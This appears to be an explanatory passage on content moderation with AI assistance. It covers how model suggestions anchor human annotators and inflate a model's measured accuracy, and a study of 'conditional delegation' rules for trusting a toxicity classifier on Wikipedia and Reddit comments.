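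An explanation that points to the relevant words would help someone recognise a label they had missed, but it could also make a doubtful label seem more plausible. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing the model's confidence or alternative labels to reduce the influence of a single set of suggestions, though they didn't test either.

### Grading a model on labels it influenced

Researchers often measure a model's accuracy by comparing its labels with people's. GPT-4's labels for the New York excerpts had an average F1 of 0.47 when compared with those of unaided annotators, but the same labels scored 0.79 when compared with those of annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For one label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

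The model's measured accuracy on a two-label task is the share of final labels that match its verdicts:

measured accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − s)

When a model's accuracy is measured by how often reviewers accept its verdicts, the wrong verdicts they accept count as successes. Suppose a model is right on 80% of posts, and reviewers who see its verdicts accept 95% of the right ones and overturn 40% of the wrong ones. Reviewers then accept right verdicts on 76% of posts and wrong verdicts on 12%, so the model's measured accuracy is 88%.

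Now suppose that unaided reviewers are right 90% of the time, and that a newer model is right 85% of the time. If everyone's errors are otherwise independent, the results are:

| | Unaided labels | Labels from reviewers who saw the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 90% | 84% |
| Old model's measured accuracy (really 80%) | 74% | 88% |
| New model's measured accuracy (really 85%) | 78% | 74% |

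Both models look worse than they are when scored against unaided labels, but the new one correctly scores higher. With anchored labels, the old model appears 14 points better, so a platform that relied on this comparison would keep the worse model.

Training on the anchored labels would also teach a new model some of the old one's mistakes. Kath and colleagues describe research by Zhang in which some language models consistently labelled too little content as abusive and others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much. If reviewers mostly accept such labels, the bias passes into the next classifier even though a person has approved every example.

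The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* had to give their own answer before seeing the model's, which kept their original labels independent. An expert then reviewed cases where the person and the model disagreed. This is a good way to find omissions, but correcting labels this way can only raise the model's measured accuracy. When a label is either present or absent, changing a person's answer after a disagreement always makes it match the model's, and items that both got wrong never come up for review. A fair evaluation would also need to recheck a random sample of cases where the person and the model agreed.

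### Writing rules instead of judging every post

Reviewers could avoid judging long runs of labels by deciding in advance when a model may act alone, which Lai and colleagues call conditional delegation. Their keyword rules for when to trust a classifier resemble the word filters that Reddit moderators already write for AutoModerator. The researchers had once run a version of their classifier in a Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to turn it off because it reported too many harmless comments.

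Participants searched for a word, looked through comments that contained it, and added the word as a rule if they were satisfied. They had to write at least ten rules. They earned ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless ones. A comparison group wrote ordinary word filters without seeing the classifier's output.

Half of the 240 participants worked with about 23,000 Wikipedia comments, similar to those the classifier was trained on. The other half worked with about 22,000 Reddit comments, on which the classifier's F1 fell from about 0.8 to 0.6. Even among its most confident "toxic" labels on Reddit, about two in five were wrong.

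The researchers measured precision both as an average over each person's rules and for all the rules together:

combined precision = toxic comments reported by any rule / all comments reported by any rule

The average precision of a set of rules can differ a lot from their combined precision. If one rule flags 100 comments with 90% precision and another flags 900 different comments with 50% precision, the average is 70% but the combined precision is only 54%. A single bad rule for a common word can therefore make an otherwise good set much less precise.

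On both sites, delegation rules, which combine people's input with the classifier, were significantly more precise than the classifier alone (p < 0.001). On Wikipedia, they also beat ordinary word filters. Some of the most productive rules used words that would be useless in an ordinary filter, such as "you", which worked well on Wikipedia because the classifier could usually distinguish a personal attack from a harmless remark.

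On Reddit, the delegation rules were no more precise on average than the word filters (p = 0.864). The classifier was too unreliable there for people's rules to compensate. A few slurs were such strong signs of toxicity that reporting every comment containing them worked better than using the classifier.

The list of influential words saved time, but on Reddit comments, people who saw it wrote rules that had lower combined precision than ordinary word filters (p = 0.004). Highlights within individual comments didn't have this effect, perhaps because they were too scattered to suggest particular words. Lai and colleagues propose listing words that the classifier handles reliably rather than those that influence it most often.

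In conditional delegation, people write rules instead of reviewing items one by one. Participants spent about ten minutes writing rules that could apply to thousands of comments, while a Snapchat moderator would review about 33 posts in that time. But a mistake in a rule affects every matching comment. The researchers concentrated on precision because Reddit moderators usually leave comments alone if no filter catches them. As a result, the experiment doesn't show how much abuse the rules would miss.

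Rules also need maintenance, since moderators often update their AutoModerator filters as language changes, and a rule that works with one version of a classifier may fail with the next. The participants wrote their rules in one short session, and the researchers leave open how moderators should monitor and revise them once the system is running.
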